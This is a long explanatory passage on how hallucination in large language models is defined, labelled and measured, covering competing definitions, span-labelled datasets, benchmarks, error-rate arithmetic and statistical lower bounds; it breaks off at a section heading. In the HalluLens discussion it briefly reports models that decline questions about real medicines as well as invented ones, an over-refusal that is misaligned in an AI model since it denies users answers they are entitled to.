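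A judge can't identify confabulation from a single piece of text, and needs the model or at least a batch of its answers. Under greedy decoding, the first invented model always gives the same answer, so its uncertainty is visible only in the probabilities. Definitions of confabulation also differ. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes it as answering without enough knowledge to support the answer. Under that description, variation between samples is a symptom of missing knowledge, and a lucky guess would seem to count as confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues exclude lucky guesses because they aren't wrong.

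### Indifference to truth

A group of philosophers at the University of Glasgow object to the word "hallucination". In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in Scientific American, they compare a chatbot with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there. Macbeth can normally trust his eyesight, but this time it has failed. They argue that a chatbot has no comparable faculty that could fail, because the same process produces its true and false sentences without checking either against the world. They prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used to mean speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

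They argue on practical grounds that the word "hallucination" encourages people to think of the program as a mind that has had a lapse. Readers may then misunderstand how it works and blame it for errors that are the responsibility of the people who build and use it.

*ChatGPT is not bullshit*, in Times Higher Education, replies that the argument misunderstands both the philosophy and the technology, and that Frankfurt's project was a moral one. The claim that nothing checks for truth fits pre-training better than later stages, in which developers may reward answers that a program has verified. The probabilities also carry some information about truth, since Cao and colleagues used them to separate true additions from false ones. Neither point refutes the philosophers, because a speaker who doesn't care about the truth can still be right most of the time.

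"ChatGPT is bullshit" applies its term to every output, stating that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things". This makes the term hard to use in a training signal. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" are equally bullshit as answers to a question about Australia's capital, the label gives no reason to make one more probable than the other. The paper's argument is a criticism of how people describe and use the technology, and it doesn't compete with the definitions that sort good answers from bad.

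### A definition with an adjustable reference

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that the definitions which do sort answers all have the same structure and differ in what they take to be true. They begin with an input x, such as a question, and an output y. To decide whether y is a hallucination, an evaluator takes these steps:

1. Choose a reference world W, which fixes what is true. Formally, W consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and rules for which states and histories can go together. In practice it may be a document, a database, a web page or the position in a game of chess.
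2. Specify the view function V(W, x), which picks out the part of that world that is relevant to the input and available to the model.
3. Set a conflict policy P, which settles which source wins when two disagree.
4. Break the output into its separate claims, C(y).
5. Apply the truth function T to each claim c. Given W and P, it returns "true", "false" or "unknown".

The output is a hallucination if T returns "false" for at least one claim.

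In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers that Haruki Murakami won it for novels that explore alienation and surrealism. The reference world is the official record, which the model can't access, and the policy is that the record overrides the model's memory. The claim about the novels is true, but Jon Fosse won the prize, so the response as a whole is a hallucination. The same test applies to actions. If an agent, a model that operates software, tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", its action implies a false claim about the page. If it reads the page correctly but clicks the wrong button, Liu and colleagues call that a planning error. They also treat ignored instructions as a separate fault, so answering "Paris" to the request for a Spanish translation would not be a hallucination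 under their definition.

The paper opens with a case that it doesn't work through formally. A model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. Its answer makes two claims, that Holmes is a fictional character and that he has no real address.

The answer claims that Holmes is fictional and that he has no address. If the reference world is the passage and the policy lets nothing override it, the first claim is unknown, because the passage doesn't mention whether Holmes is fictional. The second is false, because the passage gives him an address, and one false claim is enough to make the answer a hallucination. If the reference world is the real one and the policy lets real-world facts override the passage, both claims are true, so the same answer to the same passage isn't a hallucination.

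The alternative answer, "221B Baker Street", is true in the world of the passage. In the real world, it is false if the evaluator reads it as a claim about where a living man resides, but true if read as a claim about the stories. How an evaluator extracts claims can therefore matter as much as the choice of world, and Liu and colleagues leave the extraction method to whoever designs the test.

One objection is that a definition that allows either verdict on Holmes doesn't define much. Liu and colleagues reply that researchers already make these choices without stating them, and that stating them makes results comparable. For example, a model can get better at faithful summaries while getting worse at factual questions, because the two tests use different reference worlds. For open-ended questions, where no complete record of the world exists, they recommend a limited, dated reference such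 as a snapshot of Wikipedia. They accept that this measures agreement with the snapshot rather than absolute truth. Their reply works well for people who build benchmarks, but less well for someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, because that person hasn't chosen a snapshot and wants the correct city.

Unverifiable claims are a more serious difficulty. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country invented for a Marx Brothers film, and a retrieved document states that it is fictional and has no capital. The model names a capital and adds that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues mark the capital as false and the population as unknown. By their definition, a model that gave only the population would not be hallucinating, even though it invented the figure. Huang and colleagues would call the figure a fabrication.

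The gap also affects older research. Most of the hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues found were extrinsic in the source-based sense. The natural verdict on such claims is "unknown", so they aren't counted as hallucinations. An evaluator can count them by adding a rule that anything missing from the article is false, or by treating each sentence of a summary as a claim about what the article contains. Both fixes fit the framework, but the evaluator has to choose one for the unified definition to reproduce the earlier results.

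Liu and colleagues' formal test also doesn't match the explanation they give with it. They describe hallucination as an inaccurate internal picture of the world, and set aside cases in which a model may register its own uncertainty but answers confidently because training rewarded confidence. But the test applies only to the claims in the output, so a false birthday fails it whether the model had learned the wrong date or had learned to guess. These guesses are what OpenAI means by hallucination. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues allow that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate through overconfidence. The formal test is more usable than the explanation because evaluators can read an output but can't easily inspect a model's picture of the world.

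Liu and colleagues argue against defining hallucination by its proposed remedies. Some researchers regard it mainly as a failure to express doubt. Liu and colleagues reply that an agent with no record of a "Submit" button may rightly report that it is unsure how to proceed, which avoids a hallucination but leaves the form unsent. Other researchers would solve the problem by retrieving documents. Liu and colleagues reply that retrieval gives the model more information, but the model may misread it, and no document settles a question such as whether birds could fly if gravity doubled.

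### Four answers under each definition

The table shows the result of applying each standard to four outputs: the invented model's "Sydney", the outdated "Tokyo", the answer "Paris", which contradicts the document about Mars, and the description of the Storyhouse bookshop. The results are for a case where "Tokyo" and "Paris" come back on every run and the details of the bookshop change.

| Standard | "Sydney" | "Tokyo" | "Paris" | Storyhouse |
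|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to a supplied source | No source to check | No source to check | Yes | No source to check |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes (factuality) | Yes (factuality) | Yes (faithfulness) | Yes (factuality) |
| Bang and colleagues | Only if no training text supports it | No | Yes (intrinsic) | Yes (extrinsic) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, because it contradicts the prompt | Yes |
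| Farquhar and colleagues (confabulation) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Scientific American ("bullshit") | Yes, as "Canberra" would be | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, if the reference is the real world | Yes against the facts of December 2024, no against a snapshot from 2023 | Yes if the document overrides the facts, no if the facts override it | Yes if the reference can rule the shop out, otherwise unknown |

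## How a definition becomes a label and a rate

A verdict such as "'Sydney' is a hallucination" applies to a whole answer, but a training loss works on one token at a time and a benchmark reports a percentage. Researchers therefore need rules for turning responses into token labels for the loss and a rate for the benchmark.

### From a sentence to its tokens

Suppose that a model writes "Marie Curie was born in Vienna in 1867", and that the standard is factual accuracy. The year is right, but her birthplace was Warsaw. An annotator, or a program doing the annotator's job, can label the tokens in four steps:

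1. Split the sentence into separate claims. Here there are two, that Marie Curie was born in Vienna and that she was born in 1867.
2. Check each claim against the chosen standard. The first is false and the second is true.
3. Mark the span of text responsible for the false claim, which is "Vienna".
4. Find the tokens in that span. If the tokenizer splits "Vienna" into "Vi" and "enna", both get the label 1, and all the other tokens get 0.

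If the standard were instead faithfulness to a supplied note that wrongly gave Vienna, every label would be 0.

The first step, splitting the text into claims, also affects the score. The Curie sentence scores 0% as one claim and 50% as two. If a program also extracted "Marie Curie was a person" as a third claim, the score would be 67%. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) credits an earlier method, FActScore, with introducing claim-by-claim scoring.

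Extraction can also drop claims. Bang and colleagues illustrate it with a sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress, which has a chrysanthemum design similar to another flag's, "but it is smaller" and sits on a white background in a square shape. Their three extracted claims cover the chrysanthemum, the background and the shape, but not the smaller size of the design, so an error about its size would go unnoticed.

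### Why a token is wrong only in context

Only claims can be true or false, so whether a token is labelled bad depends on the prefix before it. "Vienna" completes a false claim after "Marie Curie was born in", but it also appears in true sentences such as "Lise Meitner was born in Vienna in 1878" and "Marie Curie was not born in Vienna". A penalty should therefore lower the probability of "Vi", the first token of "Vienna", after the Curie prefix. Lowering its logit everywhere would also make the true sentence about Meitner less likely. Even a penalty aimed at one prefix may change the token's probability after others.

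A penalty for a wrong answer is best placed on the first token that differs from the right answer. Suppose the right answer is Warsaw, but after "born in" the model gives "Vi" a probability of 0.30 and then gives "enna" 0.95, so that "Vienna" has a probability of 0.285. Adding "enna" after "Vi" is mostly a matter of spelling. A penalty that cut "enna" to 0.50 would roughly halve the probability of "Vienna", but the difference would go to other continuations of "Vi", such as Vilnius, and not to Warsaw. Penalising "Vi" at least makes room for Warsaw. If the person was born in Vilnius, however, penalising "Vi" would also make the right answer less likely, so the penalty should go on "enna".

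Some errors have no token to penalise because the model left a word out, as when a source says that Curie was not born in Vienna and the model omits "not".

### Span labels in RAGTruth

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected human span labels for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt. Six models produced 17,790 responses by answering everyday questions from retrieved passages, describing restaurants and nightlife venues from data records and customer reviews, and summarising news articles. Annotators judged whether each response was faithful to the supplied text, and labelled each faulty span as a conflict with the text or baseless information, and as evident or subtle.

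In one example, according to the passage, 3D ultrasounds give good pictures between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and the best ones between 24 and 30. The model's output gave 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures. The annotation marks "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures" as an evident conflict. Changing either "best" to "good" or the numbers to 24 and 30 would correct it. A loss that penalised every token in the span would also lower the probability of "of" and "pregnancy", which are correct.

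Two annotators labelled each response, and a third reviewed it if they differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of responses, and their agreement on spans was 78.8%. Since 43.1% of the responses contained a hallucination, two people guessing at that rate would agree on only about 51% of responses. The span figure matters more for a token-level loss, because two people can agree that a response contains an error and still mark different words.

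Developers can also adjust the collection's standard. Niu and colleagues count unsupported additions as hallucinations even when they may be true, such as the name of a local officer, but also mark these spans "implicit_true". A developer who wants to keep helpful additions can exempt the marked spans from a penalty. Another mark identifies cases where the model took an empty field in a data record to mean "no".

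Counting hallucinations by span instead of by response can reverse a ranking of models. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model hallucinated in 1,832 of its 2,965 responses, and the 13-billion-parameter version in 1,677. But the larger model's responses contained more hallucinated spans, 3,799 against 3,302. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still uses the collection without its span detail and calculates its scores per answer.

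Human labels are expensive, so developers want to automate the labelling. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to find hallucinated spans, 18.4% of the text it flagged matched the human labels. For a Llama 2 model trained on their data, the figure was 55.6%, and the model found about half of the text that the annotators had marked. Newer detectors are probably better, but if a training loss had used this model's labels, over two-fifths of the penalties would have fallen on text that the annotators had not marked.

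### The three tasks in HalluLens

HalluLens, a benchmark by Bang and colleagues, tests models without a source document. A program generates new questions for each evaluation, so developers can't train on them in advance.

| Task | What the model receives | What the benchmark measures |
|---|---|---|
| PreciseWikiQA | 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia | Refusals as a share of all questions, wrong answers as a share of attempted answers, and right answers as a share of all questions |
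| LongWiki | 250 requests for a paragraph or more | Refusals, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, and how many supported claims the answer contains |
| NonExistentRefusal | 9,950 questions about invented species, medicines, businesses, events and products | The share of questions in which the model treats the invented thing as real |

For PreciseWikiQA, another language model first checks whether the response is a refusal and then whether the answer is right. An answer it can't verify counts as wrong. The model's judgments matched the researchers' checks on 96.67% of refusals and 95.56% of answers. The reference answers also come from a program, and 97.2% of those Bang and colleagues checked were correct.

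LongWiki uses two measures because a model could otherwise score well by writing a single safe sentence. Precision is the share of claims in the answer that are supported. Recall@32 is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1. The final score, F1@32, is the harmonic mean of the two. An answer with 16 claims, 12 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.375 and a final score of 0.50. Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than Qwen2.5-14B (65% against 53%) but a slightly lower final score (58.5% against 60.1%), because it provided fewer supported claims.

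In NonExistentRefusal, the automatic judge agreed with people 94.77% of the time. A model can do well on this task by refusing too often. For example, Google's Gemma models declined to answer all the questions about invented medicines, but they also decline to answer questions about real ones.

Judges with these error rates are good enough to compare models that are often wrong, but they are much less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose that 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong and that the judge mislabels 4.4% of the wrong answers and 4.4% of the right ones. It would flag about 19 wrong answers and 43 right ones, so the reported error rate would be 6.2% instead of 2%. If a training loss penalised the flagged answers, most of the penalties would fall on correct ones.

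### What the rate is a share of

OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. OpenAI uses the share of all questions a model gets wrong as its hallucination rate, but the same results give two other rates.

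| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Errors per question | 26% | 75% |
| Errors per attempted answer | 26/48 = 54% | 75/99 = 76% |
| Errors per question not answered correctly | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the newer model but makes nearly three times as many errors per question. The newer model still gets more than half of its attempted answers wrong. Errors per question measure how much false information a model produces over the whole test. Errors per attempted answer are more relevant to a user who has just received a definite answer.

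Which of two models has the lower error rate can also depend on whether errors are counted per attempted answer or per question. On PreciseWikiQA, the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters refused 83% of the questions and got 48% of its attempted answers wrong, or 8.2% of all questions. The 405-billion-parameter version refused 57% and got 27% of its attempts wrong, or 11.6% of all questions. The smaller model has the lower error rate per question only because it attempts so few questions.

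The last row of the table uses the definition from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 specialist questions that models answer without documents or tools. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partially. A model therefore gets a lower rate if it declines a question instead of answering it wrongly. In November 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 26% and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 81%. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, against 39% for GPT-5. Per hundred questions, Haiku gave about 22 wrong answers and 16 right ones, while GPT-5 gave about 49 and 39. Leaving partial answers aside, 42% of Haiku's answers and 44% of GPT-5's were correct, so the two were about equally reliable when they answered.

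### The same models on different tests

Rankings also depend on whether the test supplies a source. The company Vectara runs a leaderboard for summaries, where a detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1 and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues report that in December 2024, GPT-4o had a rate of 1.5% on this leaderboard and the largest Llama 3.1 model had 3.9%. On their own tests without a source, Llama did better. GPT-4o got 45% of the PreciseWikiQA questions it attempted wrong, compared with 27% for Llama, and treated 42% of the invented things as real, compared with 7% for Llama.

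More recent results show a similar split. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) gave models up to 200,000 tokens of documents and asked about things that were in them and things that didn't exist. With 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% for grounding, its ability to read the documents correctly, but made up information in answer to 30.4% of the questions about nonexistent things.

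The website CodingFleet reproduces Vectara's hallucination rates for May 2026: 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.8% for Kimi K2.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Haiku, the smaller Claude model, hallucinated less than Opus when summarising. On the specialist questions of November 2025, it answered far fewer correctly than an earlier Opus, version 4.1, which got 36% right. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the Opus versions differ and one test measures hallucination while the other measures accuracy. Vectara's rates are much higher than those of 2024, but it has changed its set of articles, so the rise isn't evidence that models have become less faithful.

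The gaps between the 2026 models are small, and the leaderboard's scores depend on its detector. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, which describes Vectara's own work, Tamber, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that current detectors have limitations. A difference of one or two percentage points is therefore weak grounds for choosing between models.

### Uncertainty as a substitute for labels

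Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to use the model's own uncertainty to decide which responses to distrust. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 measures of uncertainty on RAGTruth and the three HalluLens tasks. The table gives average scores for four of these measures and for response length. A score of 0.5 is again chance, and 1 is perfect.

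| Measure | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the log-probability of the response | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The first measure sums the cross-entropy losses that the model would have on its own response. Claim-conditioned probability compares, among the most likely alternatives at each position, the probability of those that agree in meaning with the probability of those that conflict. Semantic density measures how closely other sampled answers agree in meaning with the response.

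Semantic density was among the best measures for short factual answers but did worse than chance on RAGTruth, where none of the 46 measures clearly beat counting the tokens in a response. Long responses have more room for errors. For the larger of the two Llama 2 models tested, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth.

Agnimo and colleagues also compared how the measures ranked, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement was only 0.09 to 0.13 across datasets with the same model, but 0.30 to 0.71 across models with the same dataset. Which measure worked best therefore depended more on the type of hallucination than on the model.

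The study covers only three small, old models (Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2) because RAGTruth's human labels apply to the exact responses those models wrote. Current models may behave differently. But a developer who plans to penalise uncertain responses should first check against human labels that uncertainty correlates with the kind of hallucination the training is meant to reduce.

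## What the cross-entropy loss penalises

The cross-entropy loss uses no hallucination labels, but training on it lowers the logit of every wrong city in the Australian example. A short derivation shows by how much.

### The push on each logit

Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives

loss = −z_ref + ln(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

where z_ref is the logit of the reference token. If logit z_i rises slightly, the second term rises at the rate exp(z_i) divided by the total, which is p_i. The first term falls at the rate 1 if token i is the reference, and otherwise stays the same. Training moves each logit in the direction that lowers the loss, so the push on it is

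push_i = y_i − p_i

where y_i is 1 for the reference token and 0 for all the others. Researchers call this list of a single 1 and many 0s a one-hot vector. The last column of the table gives the probabilities after adding each push to its logit once.

| Next token | y | Probability | Push | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.468 |
| Sydney | 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.346 |
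| Melbourne | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.136 |
| Perth | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.050 |

The four pushes sum to zero, and Sydney receives three-quarters of the downward push because it has three-quarters of the competitors' probability. Perth's logit falls, but its probability stays at 0.050 because the total in the softmax falls too. The loss drops from 1.61 to 0.76. On the next step, the pushes on Canberra (+0.53) and Sydney (−0.35) would be smaller, and they keep shrinking as Canberra's probability approaches 1. The standard loss already pushes "Sydney" down, so any extra penalty on it adds to that push.

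A real training program adjusts the token vectors w_i and the prefix vector h. Each logit is computed from h and one token vector, so the program can't adjust the four logits independently. It moves h in the direction of the vector for "Canberra" minus the probability-weighted average of all the token vectors. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" have similar vectors, as two Australian cities might, moving h towards "Canberra" may also raise the logit of "Sydney".

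### Frequency in the text

A prefix may occur many times in the training text with different continuations. Suppose that "The capital of Australia is" occurs 100 times, followed by "Canberra" 70 times, by "the" 25 times (as in "the city of Canberra") and by "Sydney" 5 times. The average push on each token's logit is the token's frequency after this prefix minus the probability the model gives it, so every push is zero when the model gives "Canberra" 0.70, "the" 0.25 and "Sydney" 0.05. If the model gave "Sydney" only 0.01, the average push on its logit would be +0.04, towards the wrong answer, because the loss penalises any departure from the frequencies in the text, even one that makes the model more accurate.

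The loss penalises a true alternative to the reference token just as it penalises a false one. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model gives "the" and "Melbourne" a probability of 0.15 each, the negative gradient is −0.15 for both logits, although "the" could lead to a true sentence. Training documents that do continue with "the" raise its logit again, but a true wording that appears in no training document gets no such increase.

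The loss also gives every position equal weight. Doubling the probability of "Canberra" from 0.40 to 0.80 lowers a document's total loss by 0.69, and so does doubling the probability of a comma. A model can therefore lower its average loss a good deal by learning punctuation and grammar without getting any more facts right.

Good prediction can even require giving probability to sentences that would be false if the model generated them. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use the example of a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. "Sandwich" is a useful suggestion after "tuna" on a phone keyboard, but a model that makes up whole posts of this kind will nearly always write something false, because most combinations of person, food, place and day never happened.

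A lower loss doesn't guarantee that the reference token ranks first either. When Canberra's logit alone rose by 1 in the earlier example, the loss fell from 1.61 to about 0.91, but "Sydney" was still more probable, at 0.45 to Canberra's 0.40. Only a loss below 0.69 guarantees first place, because the reference then has more than half of the probability. Above that level, the ranking depends on how the other tokens share the rest. If "Canberra" has 0.30, the loss is 1.20 however the remaining 0.70 is divided. Greedy decoding would produce "Sydney" if it had 0.65 of that remainder, but "Canberra" if seventy other tokens had 0.01 each.

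### Reference prefixes and generated prefixes

Exposure bias is the mismatch between the prefixes a model is trained on, which come from the training text, and the prefixes it generates itself. For example, training computes a loss for the token after "The capital of Australia is Canberra", but it computes none for the token after "The capital of Australia is Sydney" unless a training document contains that false sentence.

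The best continuation of "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would be a correction, but published text seldom contains one because writers usually delete their mistakes. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about the prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which no true list can follow. If a model's training text lacks such retractions, the model is unlikely to break off and say that it doesn't know.

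Kalai and Vempala doubt that predicting one token at a time is a statistical cause of hallucination. The log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training on tokens and training on whole documents have the same objective. A model that matched error-free text perfectly would never pick a false token, so it would never have to continue from one. OpenAI draws a comparison with people, who also speak one word at a time. Kalai and Vempala accept that transformers may start sentences they can't finish truthfully because their computation is limited. Exposure bias can therefore explain how one error leads to others, but not why the first one occurs.

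### From classifying statements to generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue on statistical grounds that a base model, meaning one that has had only pre-training, will produce errors even if its training text contains none. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is the peer-reviewed version of the OpenAI paper and was published in *Nature* in April 2026.

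The proof that pre-training leads to errors has to use the fact that pre-training rewards accurate prediction, because a model that predicts poorly can avoid errors altogether. It could always reply "I don't know", or only recite documents from error-free training text, but in both cases it would be a poor predictor of new text. A model that matched the true distribution of valid text exactly would also make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data.

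It does so by comparing two tasks, generating valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. The argument runs as follows:

1. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text comes only from V. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to E.
2. Set a classification test. Half of the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random.
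3. Use the model as a classifier. Label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and label it an error otherwise.
4. Count the errors labelled valid. Each adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate but more than 1/|E| to the model's error rate, so these mistakes cost at least twice as much in generation.
5. Count the valid texts labelled as errors. If the model is calibrated, everything below the threshold has the same total probability under the model as in the training distribution. The valid texts there can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total under the model, since each has at most 1/|E|. The remaining probability must be on errors.

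Together, the last two steps give

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration.

To see how the formula works, suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday, never abstains, and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. This is correct for every date except the true one, which gives a misclassification rate of 0.5. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

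### The role of calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Kalai and colleagues need only a weak version of calibration. Their δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training distribution.

If each city in the Australian example is treated as a complete answer and only "Canberra" is valid, the threshold is 1/3, and only "Sydney" has a probability above it. The model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.60 and the training distribution gives it zero, so δ is 0.60, which is also the size of the loss gradient on Sydney's logit.

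Pre-training tends to make δ small. Scaling the probabilities of everything above the threshold up or down, then renormalising so that all probabilities sum to one, changes the loss at the rate δ. If δ is above zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment hasn't finished training. For the unfinished Australian model, the misclassification rate is 2/3 and the bound is 1.33 − 0.33 − 0.60 = 0.40, half its actual error rate of 0.80. More training on this fact could bring the error rate to zero.

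Calibration alone is not evidence of knowledge, because a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero. For the same reason, Kalai and Vempala measure calibration over pieces of information instead of tokens. Old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, had well-calibrated token probabilities but produced mostly gibberish. A fact can also be worded in many ways, each with a low probability. However, calibration over facts is hard to measure in ordinary text.

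The evidence that large models are calibrated is therefore indirect. Both papers reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pre-trained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning. As Kalai and Vempala note, calibration on a multiple-choice test isn't the kind their theorem uses.

### Facts that appear once

The bound is most useful for arbitrary facts, which a model cannot predict from patterns in the text. Suppose the training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues call this 20% share the singleton rate.

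Alan Turing estimated the probability that the next item in a sample will be new as the share of items that have appeared only once. By this estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would concern people missing from the training text. If prompts follow the same distribution and the text contains no abstentions, a calibrated base model will have to guess the birthdays of such people 20% of the time, and 364 out of 365 guesses will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that such a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

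The theorem uses the birthdays that appear once in the training data to estimate how many never appear. A model may still memorise every birthday in the data, including those that appear only once, so the people mentioned once aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves the result by imagining that someone draws the unseen birthdays at random after training has finished. The model's probabilities can't depend on dates that nobody has drawn yet, so its classifier does no better on them than a coin toss. With 99% probability, the full bound is

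error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. The correction terms matter for smaller collections. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 19% for a billion examples and 8% for a million. For 100,000 it is below zero, which guarantees nothing. The figure of "at least 20%" is thus a rounded statement of the limit for very large collections. The supplement also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate, so no proof could raise the minimum much for calibrated models in general.

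Adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't remove these errors. A calibrated model would learn to give that answer as often as it appears in the text, and would guess the rest of the time.

Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem covers a simpler case without prompts or abstentions. It assumes at most one fact per document, far more possible falsehoods than facts, and no way to tell which unseen statements are more likely to be true. In the theorem's simplest form, the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen only once in training, minus miscalibration and two corrections that are small for large training sets. If half of the posts about people's lunches appeared only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described.

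### Errors that the singleton rate leaves out

National capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound does not imply that models will get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely do. If a model kept naming Sydney as Australia's capital, the error would therefore need another cause, such as false statements in the training text or a model that has learned poorly.

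Invented references to books and articles have been among the best-known hallucinations, yet few publications should be singletons, meaning that they appear only once in the training data, because most are listed in several places, including catalogues and personal web pages. Kalai and colleagues reply that the theorem gives only a minimum hallucination rate and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This is consistent with the theorem, but it means that the singleton rate fails to predict invented references.

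The general bound also covers models that can't represent the right answer. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it can use only "out of", so "her mind" has the same probability after both prompts, as does "his mind". Its error rate across the two prompts is therefore at least one half. More training text wouldn't help, but a model that could use the first word would easily choose correctly.

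### Tests and extensions of the theorem

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier theorem on models small enough to control every variable. They took film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often each record appeared in the training data. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 records at a time. They counted a generated record as a hallucination if it combined real items into a false record.

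As the share of facts seen once went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below 100% partly because miscalibration also rose, which the theorem subtracts from the minimum hallucination rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so their results support the direction of the effect more than any particular rate.

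They also deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some training examples, as few as 5% of them. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. The result is a reason to question the common practice of removing all duplicates from training data. Their paper lists two reviewers, "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech, whose initials and affiliations match Kalai's and Vempala's. The experiments are useful evidence, but the review was probably not independent of the theory.

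Even if miscalibration can reduce hallucination, a base model can't reliably avoid it just by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026) show this in *Innovation*, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model that only repeats true training statements can't hallucinate, so hallucination requires innovation. They prove that innovation also leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. They also show that more data alone won't eliminate hallucination in a model that still innovates. One version of the earlier bound hadn't ruled this out, because it grew weaker as the training set grew.

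This conclusion depends largely on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that has learned addition can produce a correct sum that nobody has written down. Kalai and Vempala exclude such systematic facts from their theorem and see no statistical reason for models to get them wrong. Das and Srivastava cite a 2024 result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who showed that a program given only valid examples of an unknown language can eventually generate new strings that all belong to it. According to OpenAI, this line of work has found a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output. How far the pessimistic results apply to a subject therefore depends on how much of it follows patterns.

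### Base models and models that abstain

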